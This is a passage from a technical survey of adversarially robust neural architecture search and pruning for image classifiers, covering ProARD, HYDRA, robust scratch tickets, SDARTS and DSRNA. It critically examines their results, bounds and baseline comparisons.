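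The training program samples architectures uniformly, within limits on their size. For the first 500 epochs it samples only the blocks, because the supernet hardly converged when the channels also varied from the start. For the next 500 it samples both blocks and channels. Each architecture trains for 20 epochs, so the supernet trains on about 50 architectures.

The loss comes from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs f on the clean and the perturbed image:

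L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

A smaller λ puts more emphasis on robustness. To save time, most of the attack's gradient steps pass through only the first layer.

After training, the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II searches for good sub-networks. It copies each candidate's weights from the supernet and measures its clean error, error under a PGD attack and number of parameters. One candidate dominates another if it is no worse on any of the three measures and better on at least one. For example, a candidate with 25% clean error, 68% adversarial error and 1.7 million parameters dominates one with 27%, 70% and 1.8 million, but not one with 30%, 69% and 1.2 million, which is less accurate but smaller. The algorithm favours candidates that no other dominates, recombines their blocks and channel settings, and makes occasional random changes. It repeats this for 20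 generations and produces a set of sub-networks with different trade-offs to choose from.

The inherited weights were good enough for ranking candidates but were a poor starting point for a finished network. Xie and colleagues compared fine-tuning the selected sub-networks' inherited weights with training new weights from a random start, using the same settings. Training from scratch gave better clean and robust accuracy however they had trained the supernet. They concluded that the supernet should be used to find the architecture, not to supply its weights, and suspected that 20 epochs per architecture had been too few.

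That figure fits a rule of thumb in *Weight subcloning* (2023) that a sub-network's effective training is the total number of epochs divided by the number of sub-networks visited, here 1,000 divided by 50. But too little training can't be the whole explanation, because even brief training ought to help a little, and here the shared weights were a worse starting point than random ones.

### Why sub-networks interfere with one another

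A shared weight has to suit every sub-network that uses it. Suppose a wide sub-network has the loss (w − 1)² and a narrow one has the loss (w − 3)², where w is a weight they share. Each could reach a loss of zero if trained separately, but together they settle at w = 2, where both have a loss of 1. Between 1 and 3, a gradient step for one sub-network undoes part of the last step for the other. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the smaller sub-networks tend to suffer most.

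Batch normalisation also causes errors, but only after training. During training, the layer subtracts the mean of the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. In deployment, it uses running averages of the mean and variance instead. A channel might have mean 4 and variance 4 in the full-width network, but mean 2 and variance 1 at half width, where fewer channels feed into it. If both widths train equally often, the running averages end up near 3 and 2.5. The channel's normalised mean is then 0.63 in the full network and −0.63 in the narrow one, when it should be 0 in both. Similar errors occur in every normalisation layer, which is why Ning and colleagues got meaningless scores until they recomputed the averages for each sub-network.

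Slimmable networks, which train one set of weights to work at several widths, avoid the problem by giving each width its own normalisation layers. Adversarial training adds a further mismatch, between clean and attacked images. In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 separately for several values of λ, using a loss that weighted clean images by 1 − λ and adversarial ones by λ. They then compared the running averages in the last normalisation layer. The averages at λ = 0 differed clearly from those at λ = 0.1, while the averages for all the nonzero values largely overlapped.

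Wang and colleagues wanted a single network whose user could set λ after training. With ordinary normalisation, changing λ had little effect on their SVHN network, which had about 62% robust accuracy and under 94% clean accuracy at every λ from 0.1 to 1. They then gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values. With these layers, changing λ could move the network from 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy to 97.1% clean and 37.3% robust accuracy.

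Their extended method, OATS, also lets the user choose among three widths. It replaces each normalisation layer with six, two per width. For every batch, the training program attacks the network at each width separately, adds up the gradients and then updates the shared weights. On CIFAR-10, the most robust setting at three-quarters width beat a simpler slimmable network by 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of robust accuracy. The simpler network also shared weights between widths, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by sharing them. Wang and colleagues left out quarter width because its robust accuracy was too low to be meaningful, which they attributed to its small capacity.

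Tareen and colleagues found that the output layer was another source of conflict. They gave each width in OATS its own output layer and left the convolutions shared. With eight widths on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by up to 4.7 points and robust accuracy under PGD-7 by up to 7.7. The typical benefit is smaller, because these are the largest gains across the widths and come from the best of several runs. On CIFAR-100 with four widths, robust accuracy rose by at most 1.3 points.

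Private layers are practical for three or eight sub-networks, but a supernet with trillions of sub-networks can't store a separate layer for each, so it needs another way to limit the conflict.

### ProARD: a teacher and progressively smaller students

Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, changed the order in which sub-networks enter the training. They built one supernet from ResNet blocks and another from the blocks of MobileNet, a family of small networks for phones. In the ResNet version, sub-networks differ in three ways:

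- Width is the number of channels a block passes on, at 65%, 80% or 100% of the maximum.
- Expansion is the number of channels inside a block, with three settings.
- Depth is the number of blocks in each stage of the network, also with three settings.

Each block therefore has nine versions. With five stages of two, three or four blocks each, that gives (9² + 9³ + 9⁴)⁵ sub-networks, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The MobileNet version varies the size of the convolution filters instead of the width.

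Training starts with the largest network, which gets 300 epochs of TRADES with a ten-step PGD attack. This network then becomes the teacher, and the smaller sub-networks become its students. For each image the teacher supplies a full set of class probabilities, known as soft labels. ProARD takes its two losses from RSLAD, an existing method for training a single robust student:

attack: maximise over δ: KL( S(x + δ), T(x) )

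training: minimise (1 − α) · KL( S(x), T(x) ) + α · KL( S(x + δ), T(x) )

S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The teacher always receives the clean image. Suppose it gives a photograph 70% for cat, 25% for dog and 5% for fox. If the student gives 60%, 30% and 10% on the clean image, the divergence is about 0.03. If an attack changes the student's probabilities to 30%, 60% and 10%, the divergence rises to about 0.34, and most of the training signal comes from the attacked image. The true label appears in neither loss, so the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities.

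Training adds the students in three steps of 120 epochs each. Only the width varies in the first step, width and depth vary in the second, and all three settings vary in the third. The smallest students are therefore added last, when the shared weights already work in larger ones.

When Mousavi and colleagues instead sampled students of every size from the start, the results were poor. Compared with this random sampling, progressive sampling raised the best clean accuracy among the students by 13 points and the best robust accuracy by 14 for the ResNet supernet, and by 10 and 5 points for the MobileNet supernet. The gradual schedule may reduce conflict between students, but some of the gap could come from the normalisation averages. Mousavi and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed these for each student, and random sampling mixes very different students from the beginning. They also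 don't say whether the soft labels come from a frozen copy of the teacher. Without a frozen copy, the teacher changes whenever a student updates the weights they share.

To choose a student for a given device, Mousavi and colleagues measured the clean and robust accuracy of 2,000 students and trained a small network to predict both from the architecture settings. Its predictions were typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. NSGA-II then searched for the best predicted trade-off within a limit on computation. The table compares the chosen students with standard networks trained separately. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255.

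| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 84.7% | 52.6% | 54.6% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 | RSLAD | 86.0% | 52.6% | 55.3% | 26.5% |
| ResNet student | ProARD | 87.0% | 54.2% | 60.1% | 25.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | TRADES | 80.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | RSLAD | 81.2% | 50.5% | 54.9% | 28.7% |
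| MobileNet student | ProARD | 80.6% | 50.9% | 55.3% | 27.8% |

The students are about as robust as the separately trained networks, slightly more so on CIFAR-10 and slightly less so than the RSLAD networks on CIFAR-100. This is a much better result than in TAM-NAS, where networks did worse with inherited weights than when trained from scratch. However, the comparison favours the students, because each is the best a search could find among a vast number of candidates, while its competitors are standard designs. On CIFAR-10 the MobileNet student also has 25% more parameters than MobileNetV3. Training the chosen students from scratch would have shown how much robustness they lose by sharing weights, but Mousavi and colleagues did not report this test. They evaluated robustness only against FGSM and PGD-20, so the robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

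Mousavi and colleagues say that ProARD takes one-sixtieth as much computation for 50 devices as running RSLAD separately for each. That would mean ProARD's 660 epochs take less computation than a single RSLAD run, which is hard to believe without a breakdown of the GPU hours. ProARD should still save a lot of computation when there are many devices, since adding another takes only a quick search.

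### HYDRA: learning which weights to keep

Pruning works at a much finer level, because it can remove individual weights inside a convolution. The full objective of HYDRA, the mask-learning method from Sehwag and colleagues, is as follows, with w held at the weights of an adversarially trained network:

minimise over m: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w ⊙ m, x + δ, y) ]

where every mᵢ is 0 or 1, and at most k of them are 1

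The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its own entry in the mask, so a 0 deletes the weight. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods for pruning robust networks and treats this optimization problem as the basic one behind them. Gradient descent can't solve it directly, because it works by small adjustments and each mask entry must be either 0 or 1.

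HYDRA gets around this by giving each weight an importance score s, which can be any real number. When the network processes an image, it uses only the k weights whose scores have the largest magnitude. When the gradient comes back, the training program ignores the yes/no step and updates every score as if the score itself had multiplied the weight:

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ wᵢ · ∂L/∂(wᵢmᵢ)

This trick is called straight-through estimation. For example, say a unit has three inputs and may keep two of its weights. The loss falls by 1 for each increase of 1 in the unit's output, and the step size is 0.1.

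| Weight | Input | Score | Kept? | Gradient | New score | Kept now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | yes | −0.5 | 0.95 | yes |
| −0.4 | 1 | 0.50 | yes | +0.4 | 0.46 | no |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.45 | no | −0.6 | 0.51 | yes |

The third weight contributed nothing to the output, but it still received a gradient because the formula estimates what it would have contributed. Its score overtakes the second weight's, and the output rises from 0.1 to 1.1. The gradient is only an approximation, since the real loss doesn't change until two scores swap places.

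The starting scores matter a lot. Sehwag and colleagues set them in proportion to the weights, so the search starts close to magnitude pruning and improves from there. Magnitude pruning is the standard method of deleting the smallest weights. They spent 100 epochs on adversarial training, 20 on the scores and 100 on fine-tuning the surviving weights. The table shows clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for VGG-16, an older network with 15.3 million parameters. The attack is PGD-50 with ten random restarts at ε = 8/255.

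| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a sparse network from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| HYDRA, random starting scores (one of four types tested) | 75.3% / 44.9% | 72.4% / 42.1% | 66.3% / 36.5% |
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

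The full network had 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy, so removing 95% of the weights with HYDRA lowered each by three to four points. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 48.3% for the full network and 44.8% for the pruned one, a similar gap. The loss was much larger on ImageNet, where removing 95% of ResNet-50's weights lowered robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 32.0% to 21.4%.

Piras and colleagues point out that deleting weights scattered through a filter gives little speedup on ordinary hardware, whereas deleting whole filters speeds up the network directly. But deleting whole filters was far more damaging. With half of VGG-16's filters gone, robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with magnitude pruning.

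HYDRA normally starts from an adversarially trained network and fine-tunes the weights after pruning, but Sehwag and colleagues also tested it without either step. They took a VGG-16 trained only on clean images, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and used the adversarial loss to choose which half of its weights to keep. The resulting sub-network had 43.5% robust accuracy, all of it due to the choice of weights.

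### Robust scratch tickets

*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) went further and started from random, untrained weights. The name plays on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small sub-networks that would train well on their own, though a robust scratch ticket doesn't need that training.

The objective and the straight-through gradients are the same as in HYDRA, but the weights are random instead of trained. Fu and colleagues trained for 160 epochs, running PGD-7 against the current sub-network for each batch and updating only the scores. Results were best when all the weights in a layer were initialized with the same magnitude and random signs.

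The table compares the tickets with networks whose weights Fu and colleagues trained adversarially, all on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Weights kept | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained | 100% | 46.4% |
| Ticket in ResNet-18 | 5% | 45.8% |
| Ticket in ResNet-18 | 10% | 45.3% |
| Ticket in ResNet-18 | 20% | 42.6% |
| WideResNet-32, trained | 100% | 49.7% |
| Ticket in WideResNet-32 | 5% | 48.9% |
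| Ticket in WideResNet-32 | 10% | 43.9% |
| Ticket in WideResNet-32 | 30% | 48.9% |

Some of the tickets come within a point of the fully trained networks. The results are irregular, with a drop at 10% in WideResNet-32 and a recovery at 30%, so differences of a few points between tickets may not mean much. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, a ticket with a quarter of ResNet-101's weights reached 40.7% robust accuracy, compared with 37.1% for a trained ResNet-18 of about the same size. A ticket from ResNet-50 reached only 35.2%, which suggests that having more random weights to choose from helps.

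Fu and colleagues describe the tickets as robust "without any model training", and the search does not update the weights. But it uses labelled images, PGD attacks and gradient descent, as adversarial training does, and takes a comparable amount of computation. Learning a mask amounts to training a network in which each weight can only be zero or its random starting value. This still leaves plenty of room to fit the training data. Specifying a mask that keeps 10% of ResNet-18's 11 million weights takes about five million bits, compared with 42 bits for a DARTS cell.

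HYDRA's results also suggest that a mask, like weights, has to be learned from data. When Sehwag and colleagues learned the scores from only a few CIFAR-10 images, the mask was hardly better than magnitude pruning. Clear gains began at around 5,000 images.

The tickets therefore show that robustness does not require adjusting the weights' values, but not that a wiring pattern is robust whatever weights it carries. Fu and colleagues tested something close to this by keeping a ticket's mask, drawing new random weights and training them adversarially. For tickets with 5% to 20% of the weights, the result was no better than the original untrained ticket, and sometimes worse. Fine-tuning the ticket's own weights generally worked better, with gains of up to 3.5 points. The mask was thus useful largely because it matched one particular set of random weights.

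Fu and colleagues found less robust tickets when they had to delete whole rows or kernels within a filter, and none with decent robustness when they had to delete whole channels. Channels are much closer to what an architecture search chooses, so the tickets are poor evidence that a good architecture could make up for untrained weights.

Masks learned on adversarially trained networks were consistently more robust than scratch tickets, but masks learned on normally trained networks were less robust. Normal training seems to produce worse weights to choose from than random initialization does, perhaps because normally trained features are very sensitive to noise.

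### Switching between tickets at random

Several tickets can share one random network, since each needs only its own mask. Fu and colleagues found that an attack computed on one ticket often failed on another that kept a different share of the weights. Their defence, R2S, therefore picks one of six tickets at random for each prediction. Each ticket keeps between 5% and 30% of the weights.

In their first tests the attacker also picked a ticket at random and ran an ordinary attack on it. Five times out of six that is the wrong ticket, so much of the measured robustness comes from the attacker's bad luck. A competent attacker who knows about the switching would look for a perturbation that works against as many tickets as possible:

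maximise over δ: (1/6) · Σᵢ L(w ⊙ mᵢ, x + δ, y)

Suppose one perturbation fools only the first of the six tickets, while a second fools four of the other five. The second succeeds four times as often, but an attack on the first ticket alone does not search for it, because its gradient contains no information about the other tickets. Expectation over transformation fixes this by computing the gradient on every ticket at each PGD step and following the average. Fu and colleagues tried both this and attacking the tickets' averaged predictions. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

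| Attack on R2S | R2S | Trained ResNet-18 under the same basic attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 on one random ticket | 63.9% | 50.2% |
| PGD-20 with averaged gradients | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| PGD-20 on averaged predictions | 59.1% | 50.2% |
| AutoAttack on one random ticket | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Averaging removes almost half of R2S's apparent advantage under PGD-20. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy further, even though it targets only one ticket, usually the wrong one. Fu and colleagues did not combine averaging with AutoAttack. Doing so would probably lower the accuracy below 51.9%.

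R2S is at least as robust as its six tickets are on average, because an attacker who must use one perturbation against all of them can't do better than one who tailors a perturbation to the ticket in use. The four tickets that Fu and colleagues tested individually averaged about 45% under AutoAttack, so R2S's robustness is somewhere between roughly 45% and 52%. The trained network reaches 46.4% and has better clean accuracy, 81.7% to 77.5%. Switching between tickets may therefore add several points of robustness or none. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets only one try. An attacker who can submit the same altered image repeatedly succeeds if any one of those tries meets a vulnerable ticket.

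## Training against perturbed architecture parameters

Chen and Hsieh's attack on the architecture parameters is part of their SmoothDARTS (SDARTS) method, which has an adversarial version (SDARTS-ADV) and a random version (SDARTS-RS). They designed SDARTS-ADV only to make the search more stable, but it later appeared in a comparison of defences against altered images.

### Where DARTS goes wrong

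Zela, Elsken and colleagues, in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, showed how badly DARTS can fail on four search spaces simpler than the original. S1 offers two preselected operations on each edge. S2 offers a separable convolution and the identity, and S3 adds the zero operation. S4 offers the separable convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. Noise can only do harm, but DARTS chose it for five of the eight operations in S4's normal cell. In the other three spaces, DARTS put the identity on almost every edge, which left the cells with few weights to train.

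The supernet's validation error kept falling while the chosen architectures got worse. Zela and colleagues also tested DARTS on another search space with only 81 architectures, all of which they had already evaluated. DARTS came close to the best one, then moved to worse ones from about epoch 40.

They traced the problem to the curvature of the validation loss with respect to α. The Hessian of this loss contains its second derivatives, which measure how the slope along one architecture parameter changes as another one moves. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. If it is high, the search has ended in a narrow minimum, where even a small change in α raises the loss a lot.

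In S1 on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the test error of the retrained architecture, across 24 architectures. Some of these came from ordinary DARTS and others from versions with extra regularisation, and the regularisation could have affected the eigenvalue and the test error separately. A more direct test compared the supernet's accuracy before and after discretisation, using the same weights, and found that accuracy never dropped much when curvature was low.

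One remedy is to stop the search early. Zela and colleagues stopped once the eigenvalue, averaged over neighbouring epochs, had grown by more than a third in five epochs, and they used the architecture from five epochs earlier. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the test error from 4.66% to 3.05% in S1 and from 6.95% to 4.17% in S4.

Chen and Hsieh considered early stopping a compromise because the instability is present from the start of the search. They thought the shared weights fit little besides the current α, which also restricts the search because α can move only slightly before the weights stop working.

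### Training the weights on shifted architectures

SDARTS-ADV keeps the outer problem of DARTS and changes the inner one:

minimise over α: L_val(w̄(α), α)

where w̄(α) is the w that minimises [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L_train(w, α + δ) ]

The weights now have to keep the training loss low at the worst point in a small region around α. Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Take a gradient step on α using the validation loss, with the current weights and no shift.
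2. Run PGD-7 to find a shift δ that raises the training loss, using δ ← Π(δ + η · ∇_δ L_train(w, α + δ)). The projection Π limits every entry of δ to between −ε and ε.
3. Take a gradient step on w using the training loss at α + δ.

Every image in a batch passes through the same supernet, so all of them share one perturbation δ to the architecture parameters, whereas ordinary adversarial training perturbs each image separately. The supernet has two cells, each with 14 edges and seven operations per edge, so δ has 196 entries.

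Chen and Hsieh apply the shift after the softmax, so it changes the operations' shares directly. Seven equally weighted operations have a share of about 0.14 each. The limit ε on the shift starts at 0.03, about a fifth of that share, and grows steadily to 0.3. By the end, the shift can move a share of 0.5 to anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 during weight training.

Even this final region may be too small to cover the change made by discretisation. Discretisation rounds the leading operation's share up to 1, which is a shift of 0.3 or less only if the share is already at least 0.7. On the example edge from the background section, the convolution's share was 0.61 and would have to rise by 0.39. The method therefore depends on the loss staying fairly flat beyond the region it trains on.

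SDARTS-RS replaces the second step with a random draw, choosing each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε. The weights are then trained to minimise the average loss around α instead of the worst. This takes one extra line of code and almost no extra computation, while PGD-7 roughly doubles the search time. Chen and Hsieh found that one PGD step worked nearly as well as seven.

### Why the shifts flatten the loss

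For a small shift and fixed weights, a Taylor expansion gives the loss as

L(w, α + δ) ≈ L(w, α) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the slope with respect to α and H is the Hessian. If α is at a minimum, g is zero and only the last term matters. Suppose that δ can have an l2 length (ordinary straight-line length) of at most ε. The worst shift then points in the direction of sharpest curvature, and if κ is the largest eigenvalue,

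worst-case rise ≈ ½ κ ε²

With κ = 20, a radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss and a radius of 0.3 adds 0.9. Because the loss is cross-entropy, a rise of 0.9 multiplies the typical probability of the correct label by about 0.41, which would reduce a probability of 90% to about 37%.

With random shifts, the slope term averages to zero because each entry is as likely to be positive as negative. Products of two different entries also cancel, and the squares remain. A number drawn evenly from between −ε and ε has an average square of ε²/3, so

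average rise ≈ (ε²/6) · tr(H)

where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

The curvature depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. Suppose there is one architecture parameter and two possible settings of the weights. Setting A has a loss of 0.10 at the current α and a curvature of 20. Setting B has a loss of 0.15 and a curvature of 2.

| ε | Worst loss, A | Worst loss, B | Average loss, A | Average loss, B |
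|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 0.03 | 0.109 | 0.151 | 0.103 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.133 | 0.153 |
| 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.180 |

Ordinary DARTS would choose A. B becomes the better choice once ε passes about 0.07 under SDARTS-ADV and about 0.13 under SDARTS-RS. SDARTS-ADV thus trades some accuracy at the current α for a flatter loss at a smaller ε than SDARTS-RS does.

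The two versions also differ when α is not at a minimum, which is the case for most of the search. A worst-case shift then raises the loss through the slope as well as the curvature, so SDARTS-ADV penalises both. With many parameters, averaging over random shifts can also hide sharp directions. If the Hessian's eigenvalues are 20 and −20, for example, its trace is zero and the average loss does not rise. Chen and Hsieh therefore have to assume that the Hessian has few large negative eigenvalues.

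The same formula links curvature to the effect of discretisation, which also shifts the shares. On the example edge, discretisation moves them from 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10 to 1, 0 and 0, a shift with a squared length of about 0.25. This could raise the loss by up to 2.5 if κ is 20, or up to 0.25 if κ is 2. These figures are only a guide, because the Hessian is unlikely to stay constant over such a large shift.

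The argument has two further gaps. SDARTS flattens the training loss, but the damage from discretisation is a rise in validation loss, so the argument assumes that the two losses behave alike. Retraining also replaces the weights, as Chen and Hsieh acknowledge when they call their bound potentially loose. The more lasting benefit is probably a better choice of α, since the supernet's loss is a more useful guide when its weights also work for nearby architectures.

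Measurements support the main claim that the shifts reduce curvature. Chen and Hsieh tracked the Hessian norm on NAS-Bench-1Shot1, a benchmark that supplies the test accuracy of any architecture in its three search spaces. The norm stayed low under both versions of SDARTS. Under DARTS and three related searches, it kept growing and was more than ten times its initial size after 100 epochs.

They also tried to penalise the Hessian explicitly, estimating it from the difference between gradients on either side of α. This did better than DARTS but worse than either version of SDARTS, and it needed much more memory. They suspect the estimate covered too few of the possible directions.

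### A missing factor in the l-infinity bound

The experiments use an l-infinity limit, which restricts each entry of δ separately. For this case, Chen and Hsieh state that the curvature term is at most ε²‖H‖. Elsewhere they describe the Hessian norm as the spectral norm, the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If ‖H‖ means the same here, the bound is wrong when there are more than two architecture parameters.

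A shift with n entries, each equal to ε or −ε, has an l2 length of ε√n. The correct bound is therefore

½ δᵀHδ ≤ ½ n ε² ‖H‖

An edge with four operations gives a counterexample. Suppose the sharpest direction raises the first two shares and lowers the other two equally, so its eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½). Suppose also that its eigenvalue is 20 and the others are zero. With ε = 0.1, the shift (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) has length 0.2 in this direction and raises the loss by ½ × 20 × 0.04 = 0.4, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.2.

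With 196 entries, the correct bound is 98 times the stated one. The stated bound would hold if ‖H‖ meant the sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's entries, but the paper does not define it that way.

The error does not undermine the method, because greater curvature still means a greater worst-case rise, but it does limit where the Taylor argument applies. An l-infinity limit of 0.03 permits shifts of l2 length 0.42, and a limit of 0.3 permits a length of 4.2. With κ = 20, the formula could give a rise of 176 at the larger limit, but it is meaningless for a shift this large. The argument explains why the weights move towards flatter regions early in the search, but it can't predict the size of the effect at the end.

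### Results on unmodified images

Chen and Hsieh searched on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, then built a 20-cell network and trained it from scratch for 600 epochs on ordinary images. They also added the shifts to PC-DARTS, which uses a random portion of the channels during the search, and P-DARTS, which gradually deepens the supernet. The table shows test error.

| Search method | Without shifts | Random shifts | Adversarial shifts |
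|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.00% | 2.67% | 2.61% |
| PC-DARTS | 2.57% | 2.54% | 2.49% |
| P-DARTS | 2.50% | 2.50% | 2.48% |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so reducing the error from 3.00% to 2.61% means 39 fewer mistakes. The 3.00% is the error of the first-order variant of DARTS, which saves computation by treating the current weights as optimal. This is the right baseline because SDARTS updates α in the same way, but the second-order variant had already reached 2.76%. The improvement for P-DARTS is two fewer mistakes, which could easily be chance.

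On ImageNet, Chen and Hsieh tested the cells from the DARTS-based searches, and the error fell from 26.7% to 25.6% with random shifts during the search and to 25.2% with adversarial ones. They also searched for a language model on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. SDARTS-ADV reached a perplexity of 56.1 (lower is better), compared with 57.6 for the variant of DARTS that needs less computation. The fuller variant's architecture reached 56.2 when Chen and Hsieh trained it themselves, so SDARTS-ADV had no clear advantage over it.

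The gains were much larger in the four spaces where DARTS had failed. The table shows the test error on CIFAR-10 and, in brackets, the share of operations in the normal cell that have no trainable weights.

| Space | DARTS | SDARTS-RS | SDARTS-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 3.84% (100%) | 2.78% (12.5%) | 2.73% (12.5%) |
| S2 | 4.85% (87.5%) | 2.75% (37.5%) | 2.65% (12.5%) |
| S3 | 3.34% (100%) | 2.53% (12.5%) | 2.49% (12.5%) |
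| S4 | 7.20% (62.5%) | 2.93% (0%) | 2.87% (0%) |

Operations without weights help a network converge faster, which gives them an early advantage over convolutions that have not yet learned much. But a cell made almost entirely of such operations can't represent much, so it performs poorly after full training. SDARTS-ADV chose at most one such operation among the eight in each of these cells, and neither version of SDARTS chose noise in S4.

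Chen and Hsieh repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, for a total of 12 benchmarks. SDARTS-ADV had the lowest error on 11 of them. On average, its error was 31.1% lower than DARTS's in relative terms, and its lead over PC-DARTS was 5.3%. Four of the 11 wins were by 0.02 percentage points or less, and each figure comes from the best of four searches, chosen by validation accuracy. The evidence that SDARTS prevents the collapse is strong. SDARTS-ADV also beat SDARTS-RS on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, usually by a small margin.

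Averaged over six runs on NAS-Bench-1Shot1, the architectures DARTS chose got worse as the search went on. SDARTS-ADV was the only method in the comparison whose architectures were still improving after 80 epochs.

### Could it protect against altered images?

None of these experiments altered an image. Weights that tolerate shifts in an operation's share might also partly tolerate altered images, since both change the feature maps inside the network. But retraining discards those weights, and the SDARTS-ADV objective does not reward architectures for resisting altered images.

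An architecture alone also gives very little protection. Normally trained networks usually fall to near-zero accuracy under PGD at 8/255, as Sehwag and colleagues' VGG-16 did before they pruned it. *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (2020) describes a search designed for robustness, but without adversarial training its architecture reached only 4.68% accuracy under MIM, a multi-step gradient attack. That was 3.56 points better than PC-DARTS. *On Adversarial Robustness* found that, without adversarial training, searched architectures were more robust than hand-designed ones under small-scale attacks on small datasets and simple tasks, but less robust on larger datasets or harder tasks.

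### DSRNA's figures for SDARTS-ADV

Hosseini and colleagues nevertheless used SDARTS-ADV as a baseline for DSRNA, which searches for architectures that score well on explicit measures of robustness. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with PGD and AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a perturbation with a small l2 norm. DSRNA-CB is the version of DSRNA whose measure is a provable bound.

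| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large | 78.6% | 55.0% | 49.4% | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| RobNet-free | 82.8% | 58.4% | 52.7% | 50.1% | 47.0% |
| SDARTS-ADV | 97.4% | 63.8% | 56.9% | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| PC-DARTS-ADV | 97.5% | 65.3% | 57.1% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| DSRNA-CB | 97.4% | 69.9% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 63.0% |

If the table's figures are taken at face value, SDARTS-ADV is four points more robust than RobNet-free under PGD-20 and almost 15 points more accurate on clean images. That combination would be extraordinary. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey reached only 93.6% on clean images. In *Robust Principles* (2023), an adversarially trained network with 267 million parameters reached 92.2% clean accuracy and 66.3% under AutoAttack. SDARTS-ADV has only 3.3 million parameters, yet its clean accuracy in the table is about as high as a normally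 trained network's.

Its clean accuracy very probably comes from normally trained networks. Hosseini and colleagues list it as 97.39% with a standard deviation of 0.02, which exactly matches Chen and Hsieh's test error of 2.61% with the same deviation. The figure for PC-DARTS-ADV also matches exactly. The robust accuracies, however, are averages of five runs with a different training procedure. The clean and robust accuracies in the row therefore probably describe different networks, so they can't be used to measure how much clean accuracy was lost in gaining robustness. This doesn't apply to DSRNA's own rows, where both figures are averages of five runs.

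### Different training for different architectures

The published DSRNA paper states that the final DSRNA, SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV networks were trained with Jacobian regularisation, while the RobNets were trained adversarially. Hosseini and colleagues' earlier preprint reports the same FGSM, PGD and C&W results but does not mention this difference in training.

The Jacobian of a network is the table of derivatives of its output scores with respect to the input intensities. Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty for large derivatives to the training loss. Suppose intensities range from 0 to 1, and one output score changes by 0.01 per unit change in any one of them. Changing one intensity by 8/255 then moves the score by only 0.0003. But 3,072 such changes in the right directions move it by 0.96, and halving the derivatives would halve that total.

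This regularisation is itself a defence against altered images, and it acts on the weights during retraining. The 56.9% therefore reflects both the architecture and the defence. An ordinary DARTS or PC-DARTS network trained with the same regularisation might have scored just as well, but Hosseini and colleagues' robustness table includes neither.

It is also surprising that Jacobian regularisation would produce so much robustness, because the penalty applies to the slope at the original image, and the slope may be much steeper a short distance away. PGD can find such places, as it does in many networks trained only against FGSM. The strength of the penalty used for the baselines is not in the paper's main text.

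### Mismatched attacks

The RobNet rows appear to come from the original RobNet paper by Guo and colleagues, since the FGSM accuracies (54.98% and 58.38%) and PGD-20 accuracies (49.44% and 52.74%) are identical. Guo and colleagues used ε = 8/255 for every attack. Hosseini and colleagues also used 8/255 for PGD, but they state ε = 2/255 for FGSM. If that is correct, the RobNets faced an FGSM attack four times as large as the other networks did.

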